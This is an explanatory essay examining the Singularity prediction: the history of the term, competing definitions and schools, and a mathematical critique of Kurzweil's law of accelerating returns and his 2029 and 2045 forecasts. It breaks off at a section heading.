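# The Singularity as a prediction from exponential technological growth

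## What does "the Singularity" mean?

The technological Singularity is a predicted transition after which technology, or an intelligence greater than human intelligence, changes human life beyond recognition. Its best-known advocate is the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, who expects it around 2045. He bases the prediction on exponential growth, which is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. He finds this pattern throughout the history of technology, especially in the falling price of computing power. Critics reply that exponential growth describes how fast something changes but does not explain what causes the change. They add that an exponential curve rises by the same percentage in every unit of time, so it has no special point at which a transition could occur.

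Writers have used "the Singularity" to mean a rate of change, an event, or a limit on human foresight. How far a trend can support the prediction depends on which of these the writer means.

### The history of the word

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. He wrote that these gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point past which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. This sentence is Ulam's summary of the conversation, though later writers cite it as von Neumann's view, and it gives no mechanism, date or curve. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is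 Near*, takes it to mean that human progress is exponential, but Ulam wrote only of acceleration, which need not be exponential.

The statistician I. J. Good argued that machines able to design better machines could cause an "intelligence explosion". He introduced the term in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, leaving human intelligence far behind. The argument depends on the causal premise that a machine better at designing machines will go on to produce further improvements, and it contains no growth curve. Good thought it more probable than not that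 someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, reports that Good had described the idea in 1959, and that Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" with machine intelligence. In a 2001 interview reproduced in the SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using the term on a scientific panel in 1982. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* as his first "in-print fling" at the idea. In that piece, he wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will have reached "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable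 as the space-time at the center of a black hole. He was partly complaining as a novelist that an author who set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

Vinge gave a longer statement ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by NASA. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called superhuman intelligence "the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he argued, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He distinguished his idea from that of von Neumann, who seemed to him to be thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. All but the biological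 route depend largely on better hardware, which had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades. Although his definition of the Singularity doesn't require a hardware trend, he relied largely on this one to forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Some readers thought the definition claimed too little to argue with. When Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated it on an email list for futurists, Vinge reduced his point to two claims: that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues, and that progress would afterwards take forms that people understand less well than past advances. The economist Robin Hanson, who had been trying to hold the list to one definite thesis, then gave up. He concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when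 we get superhumans". On Hanson's reading, Vinge held separate opinions about how soon superhumans would come and how fast things would then move, but would not defend them.

Meanwhile, the word's meaning was changing. In a 1989 story in the magazine *Analog*, also quoted by the SF Dictionary, a character explains Singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that people are overwhelmed trying to keep up. The explanation doesn't mention superhuman minds. By December 1999, a writer in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* was defining the Singularity by rapid change and steep graphs of processing power. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in a letter to the magazine, later reposted in *What is the singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2001). He described the word's meaning as coming full circle. It began in mathematics, for a function that goes to infinity. Physicists then applied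 it to the center of a black hole, where gravitational forces go to infinity and the known laws fail. Vinge borrowed the idea of that failure and applied it to human foresight.

The Singularity later became associated with infinity again. Some people tried to calculate when it would arrive by matching Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to an estimate of the brain's processing power, and got 2035. Others, including Yudkowsky, who was only half serious, asked what would happen once AIs did the research that speeds up computers. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, and researchers who run twice as fast need half the time for the next one, then the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on. These times add up to four years, so speed would double infinitely many times within that period. The two ideas merged, and eventually any futuristic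 graph that went to infinity could be called the Singularity, even a graph of world population that had nothing to do with intelligence.

In *The Singularity Controversy*, a briefing for policy makers, Eden (2016) traces the term to black holes rather than mathematics. This is plainly right for Vinge's use, since his *Omni* piece mentions the black hole. But Ulam's phrase comes from a conversation between two mathematicians, so the mathematical sense is at least as likely there.

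Kurzweil has described the Singularity as a rate of change, an event and a limit on understanding. In 2005 he defined it as "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid", and its impact so deep, that human life will never be the same. He also described it as the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth, though he added that growth rates stay finite and that the change will look like a break in history to people who have not enhanced their minds. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he describes an event in which people connect their brains to artificial neurons in the cloud, merge with AI and multiply their brainpower by millions. He explains the word as a metaphor for the inability of present-day minds to comprehend so radical a shift, and he expects people to overcome that inability as they merge with AI.

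### Nine meanings and three schools

Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, collected nine meanings from the literature and noted that Vinge's 1993 essay alone mixes several of them:

- accelerating change, in which technology grows exponentially or faster and the economy and society change with it (Kurzweil);
- self-improving technology, in which better tools speed up the making of better tools;
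- an intelligence explosion, in which smarter systems make themselves smarter in a strong feedback loop (Good, Yudkowsky);
- the emergence of superintelligence;
- a prediction horizon, past which people with present knowledge cannot see (Vinge);
- a phase transition to a new form of organisation, for example one in which AIs or altered humans succeed humanity;
- a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection raises both the rewards and the instability of a system until it reaches a crisis;
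- an inflexion point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down (the forecaster Theodore Modis);
- infinite progress in a finite time, which few people, if any, think plausible.

Few people define the Singularity as infinite progress, but the idea has done disproportionate harm. According to Sandberg, the word "singularity" leads people to assume that every version involves a mathematical infinity, and so to dismiss the subject as unphysical. Another definition, the inflexion point, reverses Kurzweil's picture by making the Singularity the moment after which change slows.

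Most discussion of the Singularity falls into three schools, which Yudkowsky described in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007). He gave each school a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

Accelerating Change is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up because advances in technology help produce further advances, so people are wrong to expect only about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lives. Its strong claim is that technological change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

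Yudkowsky places Vinge in the Event Horizon school. Its core claim is that the future will differ in kind from anything before it once technology improves on human brains. Humans have been the cleverest beings on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and all technology has come from their brains. The school's strong claim is that a future shaped by superhuman minds is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting a mind requires being at least as smart as that mind. For example, a person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it would move.

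The Intelligence Explosion is the school of Good and Yudkowsky. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, and technology that raises intelligence increases the ability to produce more, which creates a feedback loop. The strong claim likens this loop to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, the process runs away. It then proceeds at the speed of transistors rather than neurons, and produces minds vastly more powerful than human ones before physical limits stop it. The growth need not follow a smooth exponential path.

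Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like. This is inconsistent with the Event Horizon, because the forecaster is trying to outguess a superhuman mind. It is also inconsistent with the Intelligence Explosion, because progress should by then be much faster than Moore's law predicts. And if a rapid climb to superintelligence is predictable, the future can't be absolutely unpredictable.

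This is a serious but limited problem for Kurzweil. A forecaster can still extend a trend up to the transition, as Vinge did. But Kurzweil goes well beyond that point when he forecasts that by 2100 the nonbiological part of human intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence. A defender can fairly answer that the Event Horizon's strong claim goes too far. A spectator who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still bet on Deep Blue to win. Hal Finney made a similar point in the 1998 email debate when he said that a butterfly knows nothing about human society, yet its built-in rule to avoid large animals predicts human behavior well enough to keep it alive. Some broad quantities might stay predictable even when particular inventions do not. The conflict with the Intelligence Explosion is harder to answer. The doubling times on Kurzweil's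 graphs come from a period when humans did the research, and he needs to explain why they should hold once much faster minds take over.

Eden is more optimistic about the word and argues that all careful accounts share three elements: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. In Eden's view, they differ mainly over whether machines or enhanced humans become superintelligent. This is a fair description of what the accounts have in common, but it leaves open which element is supposed to bring about the others, and someone can accept some of the elements without the rest. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden discusses, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, arguing that on a cosmic scale the next step need be no more important than earlier ones.

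### What would count as evidence

If the Singularity is a rate of change, the evidence for it is a long record of some quantity. The debate is then about which quantity represents technological change and whether its growth steepens.

If the Singularity is the arrival of a superhuman intelligence, a record of growth helps predict it only with an extra premise that links the measured quantity to intelligence. Vinge proposed that human-level AI would probably have to wait for hardware as powerful as a human brain, and then for some difficult software. He acknowledged that how computers compared with brains was uncertain. At a workshop in 1992, a minority of participants thought that the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case computers could fall short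 by a factor of ten billion. The gap between these estimates is about 23 doublings, or about 46 years at one doubling every two years, so even a perfectly steady trend would have left the date uncertain by decades.

Vinge also described what we would see if the Singularity did not happen. Designers would be unable to automate their own complex work, improvements in hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, and the world would have very powerful machines that never "woke up."

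The arrival of superhuman intelligence does not require acceleration. Sandberg sketches a model in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence starts very low, gains the same amount every year, and overtakes human intelligence on a definite date. The change may still feel sudden to onlookers, because people notice differences near the human level much more readily than differences far below it.

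A limit on prediction is the hardest of the three to support with a graph. The evidence has to be about what forecasters can know, and a trend that holds year after year is an example of successful forecasting. Someone can coherently argue from a reliable trend to an unforeseeable future, but only if the trend holds until trends stop being a guide, and the trend alone cannot show when that will happen.

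### Five kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor, so the time a quantity takes to double, called the doubling time, is constant. Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with lily pads that double in number every few days. The owner of a lake thinks it is safe to go on holiday when the pads cover less than 1 percent of it, but seven more doublings, a 128-fold increase, are enough to cover the whole lake.

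Growth is superexponential if its doubling time shrinks as it proceeds. In double exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The numbers soon become enormous, but they are finite at every date. Hyperbolic growth, if it continued, would reach infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Logistic growth, the S-curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Kurzweil's lily pads are an example, since the size of the lake limits how far they can spread.

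In the table, every curve starts at 1. The linear curve gains 0.5 a year, and the exponential curve doubles every two years. The double exponential curve doubles once in the first two years, twice in the next two years and four times in the two years after that. The hyperbolic curve has its singularity in year 10, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 20.

| Year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
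|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Double exponential | 1 | 2 | 8 | 128 | 32,768 | 2.1 billion | a number with 308 digits |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 1.25 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5 | infinite | no value |
| Logistic | 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 12.5 | 19.6 |

In year 2, four of the five curves are at about 2, and slightly noisy data would make them impossible to tell apart. The hyperbolic curve is the lowest until year 8, when it meets the linear one, and in year 10 it has no finite value. Its first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's series of ever faster AI researchers, and here the doublings add up to ten years.

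## What is Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns?

Kurzweil's argument uses three of these curves. He expects any single technology to follow an S-curve, technology as a whole to grow exponentially, and the price-performance of computing (the computing power a fixed sum buys) to grow double exponentially. He uses the law of accelerating returns to explain how one process can produce all three.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) recalls that as an inventor in the 1970s he realized that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, even when the engineers can get them to work. An inventor has to design for the components and markets that will exist when the product comes out, so he began to model how fast processors, memory and communications were improving. In the 1990s he gathered more data and turned the models into a general theory, the law of accelerating returns.

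### Tools, money and new paradigms

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that evolutionary processes involve feedback. Each stage uses the more capable methods from the previous stage to create the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. He counts both life and technology as evolutionary processes. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, a shorter statement he wrote for the website Edge, gives computers as an example. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. Engineers now design new computers on existing ones, which work out many of the details, and automated factories build the new machines.

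Kurzweil claims that order grows exponentially. He defines order as information that fits a purpose, which in biological evolution is survival. Doubling the size of a data file doesn't add order, but a simple theory that unites several complicated ones does. He gives no unit for measuring order, so his evidence consists of what he calls returns, such as speed and cost-effectiveness, which he expects to grow exponentially along with order.

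Spending creates another feedback loop. As computers become more cost-effective, people spend more on improving them, which raises the growth rate itself. In the 1940s the computer industry consisted of a handful of projects. By 2005 it had revenues of more than a trillion dollars a year and correspondingly large research budgets. Kurzweil concludes that information technologies have a second level of exponential growth on top of the first.

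Kurzweil argues that growth continues after a technology reaches its limits because another technology replaces it. He uses "paradigm" to mean a particular method of solving a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a flat chip. Each paradigm follows an S-curve. As it nears its limit, pressure builds for a replacement, and research money flows into finding one. In the 1950s, for example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they couldn't make them any smaller without losing the vacuum. Transistors, which already had a market in portable radios, then took over. In his view, the long exponential curve is made up of a series of these S-curves.

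Kurzweil uses the cascade to answer the common objection that exponential growth always runs out of resources. Rabbits in Australia, for example, multiplied exponentially until they ran short of food and space. He replies that technology draws on two relatively unbounded resources: its own growing stock of tools and designs, and the variety that human ingenuity and changing markets provide. He accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computing, but in 2001 he thought this limit would not be a concern before the end of the century.

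Better tools clearly help people make better tools, but this alone doesn't determine whether progress accelerates. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, better tools may only keep progress steady. The account of paradigms explains why people look for a successor to an old method and why one is often ready in time. It doesn't guarantee that a better method exists, or that it will improve as quickly as the old one did. Some critics go further and call the law circular.

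The law has become narrower over the years. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil says that the price of information technologies falls exponentially because each improvement helps engineers design the next. This version keeps the feedback between tools, but it covers information technologies rather than evolution in general and doesn't mention a second level of growth.

### Forty-nine machines

Kurzweil's best-known evidence is a chart of 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. For each machine he plotted, on a logarithmic scale, the instructions per second that $1,000 would buy in constant dollars. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on such a scale, but to his surprise the line curved upwards. Price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time of the 2001 essay. It had taken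 ninety years to reach the first million instructions per second per $1,000, and by then price-performance was rising by that much every day.

The machines belong to five paradigms. The first is electromechanical calculators, like those used in the 1890 US census. The second is machines built from relays, such as one that British codebreakers used in the Second World War, and the third is machines built from vacuum tubes, such as the one the broadcaster CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election. The fourth is transistor computers, like those used in the first space launches, and the fifth is personal computers with integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the fifth paradigm.

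The chart's main contribution to the argument is the length of its record. Price-performance had already been improving for more than half a century when engineers built the first integrated circuits around 1958, so nothing peculiar to chips can explain the whole trend. Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end no later than 2019 and that a sixth paradigm, three-dimensional circuits, would then take over. Four changes of paradigm, all within one industry and one century, are the evidence that a new paradigm always arrives in time. They show that growth need not stop when a method is exhausted, but they are too few to establish a law.

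In a Q&A accompanying *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil compares technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of a single molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics reliably predict the behavior of the gas as a whole. Likewise, he says, nobody can tell which company or technical standard will win, but the overall capability of information technology is predictable. The analogy shows how so regular a curve could emerge from rivalry, luck and failed projects, since unpredictable parts can form a predictable whole. But physicists can derive the behavior of a gas from the mechanics of its molecules, so they know when to expect that behavior to change. Kurzweil would need a similar derivation for technology to know when to expect its trend to change.

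The curve also looks different in Kurzweil's 2024 book, which charts the best computing price-performance achieved between 1939 and 2023. He describes the trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means ordinary exponential growth, and now puts the doubling time at about sixteen months. He reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when the 2005 book came out. Annual doubling over those eighteen years would have multiplied it by about 260,000.

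### The equations

The 2001 essay contains a mathematical model of the law as it applies to computing. V stands for the power of computing per unit cost, W for the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t for time. With simpler letters for the constants, the model begins with two assumptions:

V = aW

dW/dt = bV

According to the first equation, computing power is proportional to knowledge. According to the second, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Substituting one into the other gives

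dW/dt = abW

so the more knowledge there is, the faster it grows. The solution is W = W₀e^(abt), where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. This is exponential growth with a constant doubling time of about 0.69/(ab). Since V is proportional to W, computing power grows at the same rate, and Kurzweil calls the result a "regular Moore's Law."

Growth in Kurzweil's model is exponential because both relationships are exactly proportional. In a more general equation, which Sandberg discusses in his review of growth models, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its current level raised to some power. If the power is 1, growth is exponential. If it is less than 1, growth is slower than exponential, and if it is more than 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a definite date. Kurzweil's feedback between tools is compatible with all three cases, so a power of 1 needs further justification.

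Kurzweil then adds spending on computing, N, which he assumes grows exponentially:

N = N₀e^(gt)

dW/dt = bNV

Knowledge now grows in proportion to computing power multiplied by the amount spent on it. In the 2001 essay, he gives a solution of the form

V = A(B^(Ct))^(Dt)

and calls it a double exponential. This is a mistake. Raising a power to a further power multiplies the exponents, so the expression simplifies to A·B^(CDt²), an exponential of t squared. Its growth rate rises by the same amount each year, whereas in a double exponential the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

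The model's equations do lead to a double exponential when solved correctly:

W = W₀ exp[(abN₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

Here "exp" means e raised to the power of the expression in brackets, which itself contains an exponential. Kurzweil's revised model in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, has a solution of this kind. So his verbal conclusion in 2001 was right, although the underlying formula was wrong.

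Over a century, the two formulas give very different results. Suppose computing power doubles every three years at first, and every eighteen months a decade later. If the growth rate goes on doubling each decade, computing power will double about once a day after a hundred years. If the growth rate instead rises by the same amount each decade, computing power will still take more than three months to double.

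The corrected model conflicts with Kurzweil's history of computing. In its equations, the growth rate of computing power is proportional to spending. By Kurzweil's figures, that rate tripled between the early twentieth century and 2001, from one doubling every three years to one every year, so spending should have tripled too. But he also describes an industry that grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars a year. More money may well have sped up progress, but its effect must have been far weaker than in the model.

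Kurzweil's equations also omit part of his verbal argument. He says that people spend more on computers because computers have become more cost-effective, but in the model spending rises on a fixed schedule, regardless of computing power. If spending were instead proportional to computing power, knowledge would grow at a rate proportional to W² and become infinite at a definite date.

Kurzweil considers growth of this kind in the appendix and rejects it. He finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite, and he says that the trends so far match a double exponential. His alternative is based on networks. He argues that the benefit each user gets from a network such as the Internet grows with the logarithm of the network's size. If knowledge has a similar effect, its growth rate gains an extra term, W multiplied by the logarithm of W. The logarithm rises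 so slowly that knowledge stays finite at every date, and the result is again a double exponential.

Taken literally, one of Kurzweil's own remarks implies a small change to his model that would produce the kind of singularity he rules out. The model assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, which Kurzweil calls conservative because innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. For example, if a better circuit design and a better way of organizing the processor each make a computer several times as powerful, their combined effect is the product of the two gains. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) uses the same letters as Kurzweil but assumes that each added unit of knowledge multiplies computing power, so that V = e^W. If a constant number of unaided humans add knowledge at a steady rate, the result is an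 ordinary Moore's law. If computers do all the work, at a rate proportional to their speed, the equation becomes dW/dt = e^W, and its solution reaches infinity at a definite date.

In the model, feedback can produce exponential or double exponential growth, but it doesn't have to, because equally natural versions of the same feedback give slower growth or an infinite value. Kurzweil chooses between them using the data and the limits of matter and energy, so the case for a double exponential depends on the chart of machines.

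### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil uses a separate measure for technology as a whole, the paradigm-shift rate, which is the speed at which people replace one fundamental technical approach with another. He says this rate doubles about every ten years, much more slowly than the power of information technologies does, and he supports the claim with lists of milestones in the history of life and technology. He derives his most quoted figure from this rate, that the twenty-first century will bring "on the order of" 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

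The calculation is easy to check. If the rate is 1 in the year 2000 and doubles every ten years, then after t years it is 2^(t/10). Adding up the progress over a hundred years gives

(10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693. The same method gives about 14 years of progress for the whole twentieth century, while Kurzweil puts it at 25 years in 2001 and about 20 in 2005. He also says that a century's worth of progress will take only 25 calendar years. With smooth doubling, 25 years bring about 67 years of progress, and a full century's worth takes 30.

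His figures can be reproduced almost exactly by counting each decade at the rate reached at its end. The first decade of the twenty-first century counts as 20 years of progress, the next as 40, and the first half of the third as another 40, which makes 100 years of progress in 25. The full century comes to 20,460 years and the twentieth century to 20. Kurzweil could also defend a figure above 14,800 by citing his claim that the acceleration is itself speeding up. Either way, the twenty-first century has about a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth, because ten doublings multiply the rate by 1,024.

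An error of this size matters little to a claim about orders of magnitude, but an error in the doubling time would matter much more. If the rate of progress doubled every 15 years instead of every 10, the century would hold about 2,200 years of progress, and if it doubled every 20 years, about 900. The figure of 20,000 therefore depends on measuring the paradigm-shift rate accurately, and that rate is much harder to define than the price of a calculation.

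### A brain's worth of computing for $1,000

To get from computing power to dates, Kurzweil fits a formula to the twentieth-century machines. If S is the number of calculations per second (cps) that $1,000 buys, then

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The table shows what this formula gives for six dates. The doubling times follow from the slope of the curve.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
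|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |

He then estimates the computing power of a human brain. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second (cps) per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ cps. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶ cps, his estimate of what a computer would need to reproduce the functions of every region of the brain. With either estimate, $1,000 buys the computing power of one brain around 2023 on his curve, and one cent buys it around 2037. The 2005 estimate gives ten billion people a combined 10²⁶ cps, which $1,000 buys around 2049 on the same curve.

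Kurzweil stresses that large errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power would move these dates very little, and on his curve this is true. He estimates that simulating every neuron and connection in detail, rather than just the function of each region, would take about 10¹⁹ cps. That is a thousand times the 10¹⁶ cps needed to simulate function alone, but the curve reaches it less than nine years later. The dates are far more sensitive to the growth rate. If price-performance had doubled every two years from the curve's value for 2000, $1,000 would not buy 10¹⁶ cps until around 2044.

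The forecast also relies on a less visible assumption. For the years from 2000 on, Kurzweil counts the simple calculations of neural networks, computer programs loosely modeled on the brain. He assumes these are at least 100 times cheaper than an ordinary processor's calculations, and he says this changes the forecast by about six years.

Kurzweil calls sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for machine intelligence. In 2005 he expected the software to come mainly from studying the brain. He said the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, so scientists would have effective models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. Allowing time to combine the hardware and software, he forecast that computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. In this test, proposed by Alan Turing in 1950, human judges exchange text messages with a machine and with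 people and try to tell which is which. The 2029 date therefore depends on a forecast about brain science as well as the computing curve.

In the 2024 book, Kurzweil keeps the date but gives a different account of the software. He credits recent progress in AI to neural networks with many layers, which learn from large numbers of examples. The idea was old, but it became practical only when computing was cheap enough. He calculates that price-performance improved by a factor of about 2.8 billion between 1969, when an influential book set back research on neural networks, and 2016. This supports his view that cheaper hardware can make new kinds of software possible. But the advances did not come from copying the design of the brain, the route he had called the "most compelling" in 2001. The 2001 essay also describes a scenario in which neural networks learn to understand language and then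 read all of the world's literature, which is close to what happened.

He first gave the date of 2029 in 1999, when many observers doubted that a machine would ever pass the test. He notes that AI experts surveyed in 2018 expected human-level machine intelligence in about 2060, and that by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting website Metaculus had moved to 2029. He has a bet on the outcome with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules they made much harder than most versions of the test. He points out that a machine would have to hide some of its abilities to pass, since instant answers to any mathematical problem would give it away. He expects that by the time a machine can imitate a person in every respect, it will be far better than the best humans in most fields.

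### What is supposed to happen in 2045?

Kurzweil calls human-level AI "just the precursor" of the Singularity. He predicts that machines that can do the work of engineers will be able to improve their own designs, and that each improvement will shorten the time to the next. The Singularity comes when technical progress is so fast that people with unenhanced minds can no longer follow it.

In both the 2001 essay and the 2005 book, Kurzweil illustrates this with a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's scientists and thinking a thousand times faster. For them, a calendar year would be like a millennium. They would use the time to make themselves even more intelligent and faster, and at a million times human speed they would do a century's work in an hour. These figures are based only on the scientists' speed, not their greater intelligence. They also leave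 out work that can't be hurried, such as building a factory or waiting for an experiment to finish.

Good expected self-improving machines to set off an explosion, whereas Kurzweil expects them to keep technology on its existing curve, much as the transistor did when vacuum tubes reached their limit. Some critics object that progress cannot keep accelerating, because humans would be unable to keep up. Kurzweil replies that machines will take over research from humans, so the acceleration can continue. He says the cycle of self-improvement is "exactly what is predicted" by the formula for the trend.

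Kurzweil chose 2045 based on how much machine intelligence he expects to be created that year. In the questions and answers on his 2005 book, he says it will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. Two numbers in the book's appendix could explain this figure. The world was already spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000. Once $1,000 buys as much computing power as all human brains combined, a year's spending will buy a billion times that amount. But the curve reaches this level around 2049. In 2045, a trillion dollars would buy only about 24 million times the computing power of the human race, so spending would have to grow about fortyfold to reach a billion.

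It is less clear why a billion should be the threshold. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, suggests that a billion might make sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should have happened. But the group sees no reason why the events Kurzweil predicts for the mid-2040s would cause a profound transformation if those he predicts for the early 2030s would not. His other forecasts strengthen this objection. In *celebrating*, an essay reissued for the book's fifteenth anniversary, Kurzweil (2020) predicts that the total power of machine intelligence will overtake that of human brains around 2030. A reader could reasonably take that, or the first machine to pass the Turing test, as the transition.

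Kurzweil's best answer is that he defines the Singularity by its effect on human life, which needs time and a large margin of machine power. This makes 2045 a rough estimate of when the change will be overwhelming, which fits his description of the Singularity as a period. But the date then depends on how much change counts as overwhelming, a judgement that can't be derived from a growth curve.

Kurzweil has also changed what he expects to multiply. In 2005 it was the machine intelligence created in a single year, compared with all human intelligence. By 2011 he expected the intelligence of civilization as a whole to grow a billionfold by 2045, according to *Ray Kurzweil on the Coming Singularity* (2011), a notice from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The Kurzweil Library's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* quotes him as saying that humans will multiply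 their "effective intelligence" a billionfold by merging with the intelligence they have created. In the 2024 book, he predicts that people will extend their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045.

Computing hardware could increase a billionfold without any change to human brains. Extending people's minds also requires a way to connect them to that hardware. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil expects this to begin in the 2030s with the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in complex thought. AI would then be an extension of human beings rather than a competitor. The computing trend can't be used to predict when surgeons or engineers will be able to make such a connection safely, so predicting this version of the Singularity also requires a forecast about medicine and nanotechnology.

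## Can an exponential curve contain a singularity?

Kurzweil gets his dates from a smooth curve, but the word "singularity" suggests a point where a curve breaks down. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical chapter on his forecasts, the curve is the rate of progress, which Kurzweil claims is growing exponentially. An exponential has a finite value at every date, so a singularity in the mathematical sense needs a different kind of growth.

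### One equation, three outcomes

The general growth equation in Sandberg's review of models is

dx/dt = g·x^φ

Here x is the quantity that grows, such as knowledge or computing power, t is time, and g is a constant that scales the speed of growth. The exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly the present level of x feeds back into its growth. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, g·x^(φ−1).

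If φ is 1, the percentage growth rate doesn't depend on x, so growth is exponential. If φ is below 1, the percentage rate falls as x rises. With φ = 0.5, for example, x eventually grows in proportion to the square of time. If φ is above 1, the percentage rate rises with x. Each doubling then takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. These times add up to a finite total, so x doubles infinitely many times by a definite date.

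To find that date in one case, let φ be 2, g be 0.1 per year and x start at 1:

dx/dt = 0.1x²

Dividing by x² and integrating from the start gives

1 − 1/x = 0.1t

x = 10/(10 − t)

The denominator reaches zero in year 10, and x becomes infinite. This is the hyperbolic curve from the earlier comparison of five kinds of growth.

For any exponent φ above 1, with x starting at 1, the singularity occurs at time 1/(g(φ − 1)). With g still at 0.1, an exponent of 1.1 puts it at year 100, and an exponent of 1.01 at year 1,000. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) was surprised that such a small change to the equation could produce a singularity. He found that the singularity recedes into the future as the exponent approaches 1, but disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1.

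| Year | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0.5 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4 | 12 | 30 | 36 |
| φ = 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 148 | 8,103 | 22,026 |
| φ = 1.1 | 1 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 9.3 | 1,024 | 10 billion | infinite |
| φ = 2 | 1 | 2 | infinite | no value | no value | no value | no value |

Only the curve for 1.1 has a singularity, but for the first ten years it stays within 6 percent of the curve for 1, a gap that noisy data could easily hide.

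### The moving knee

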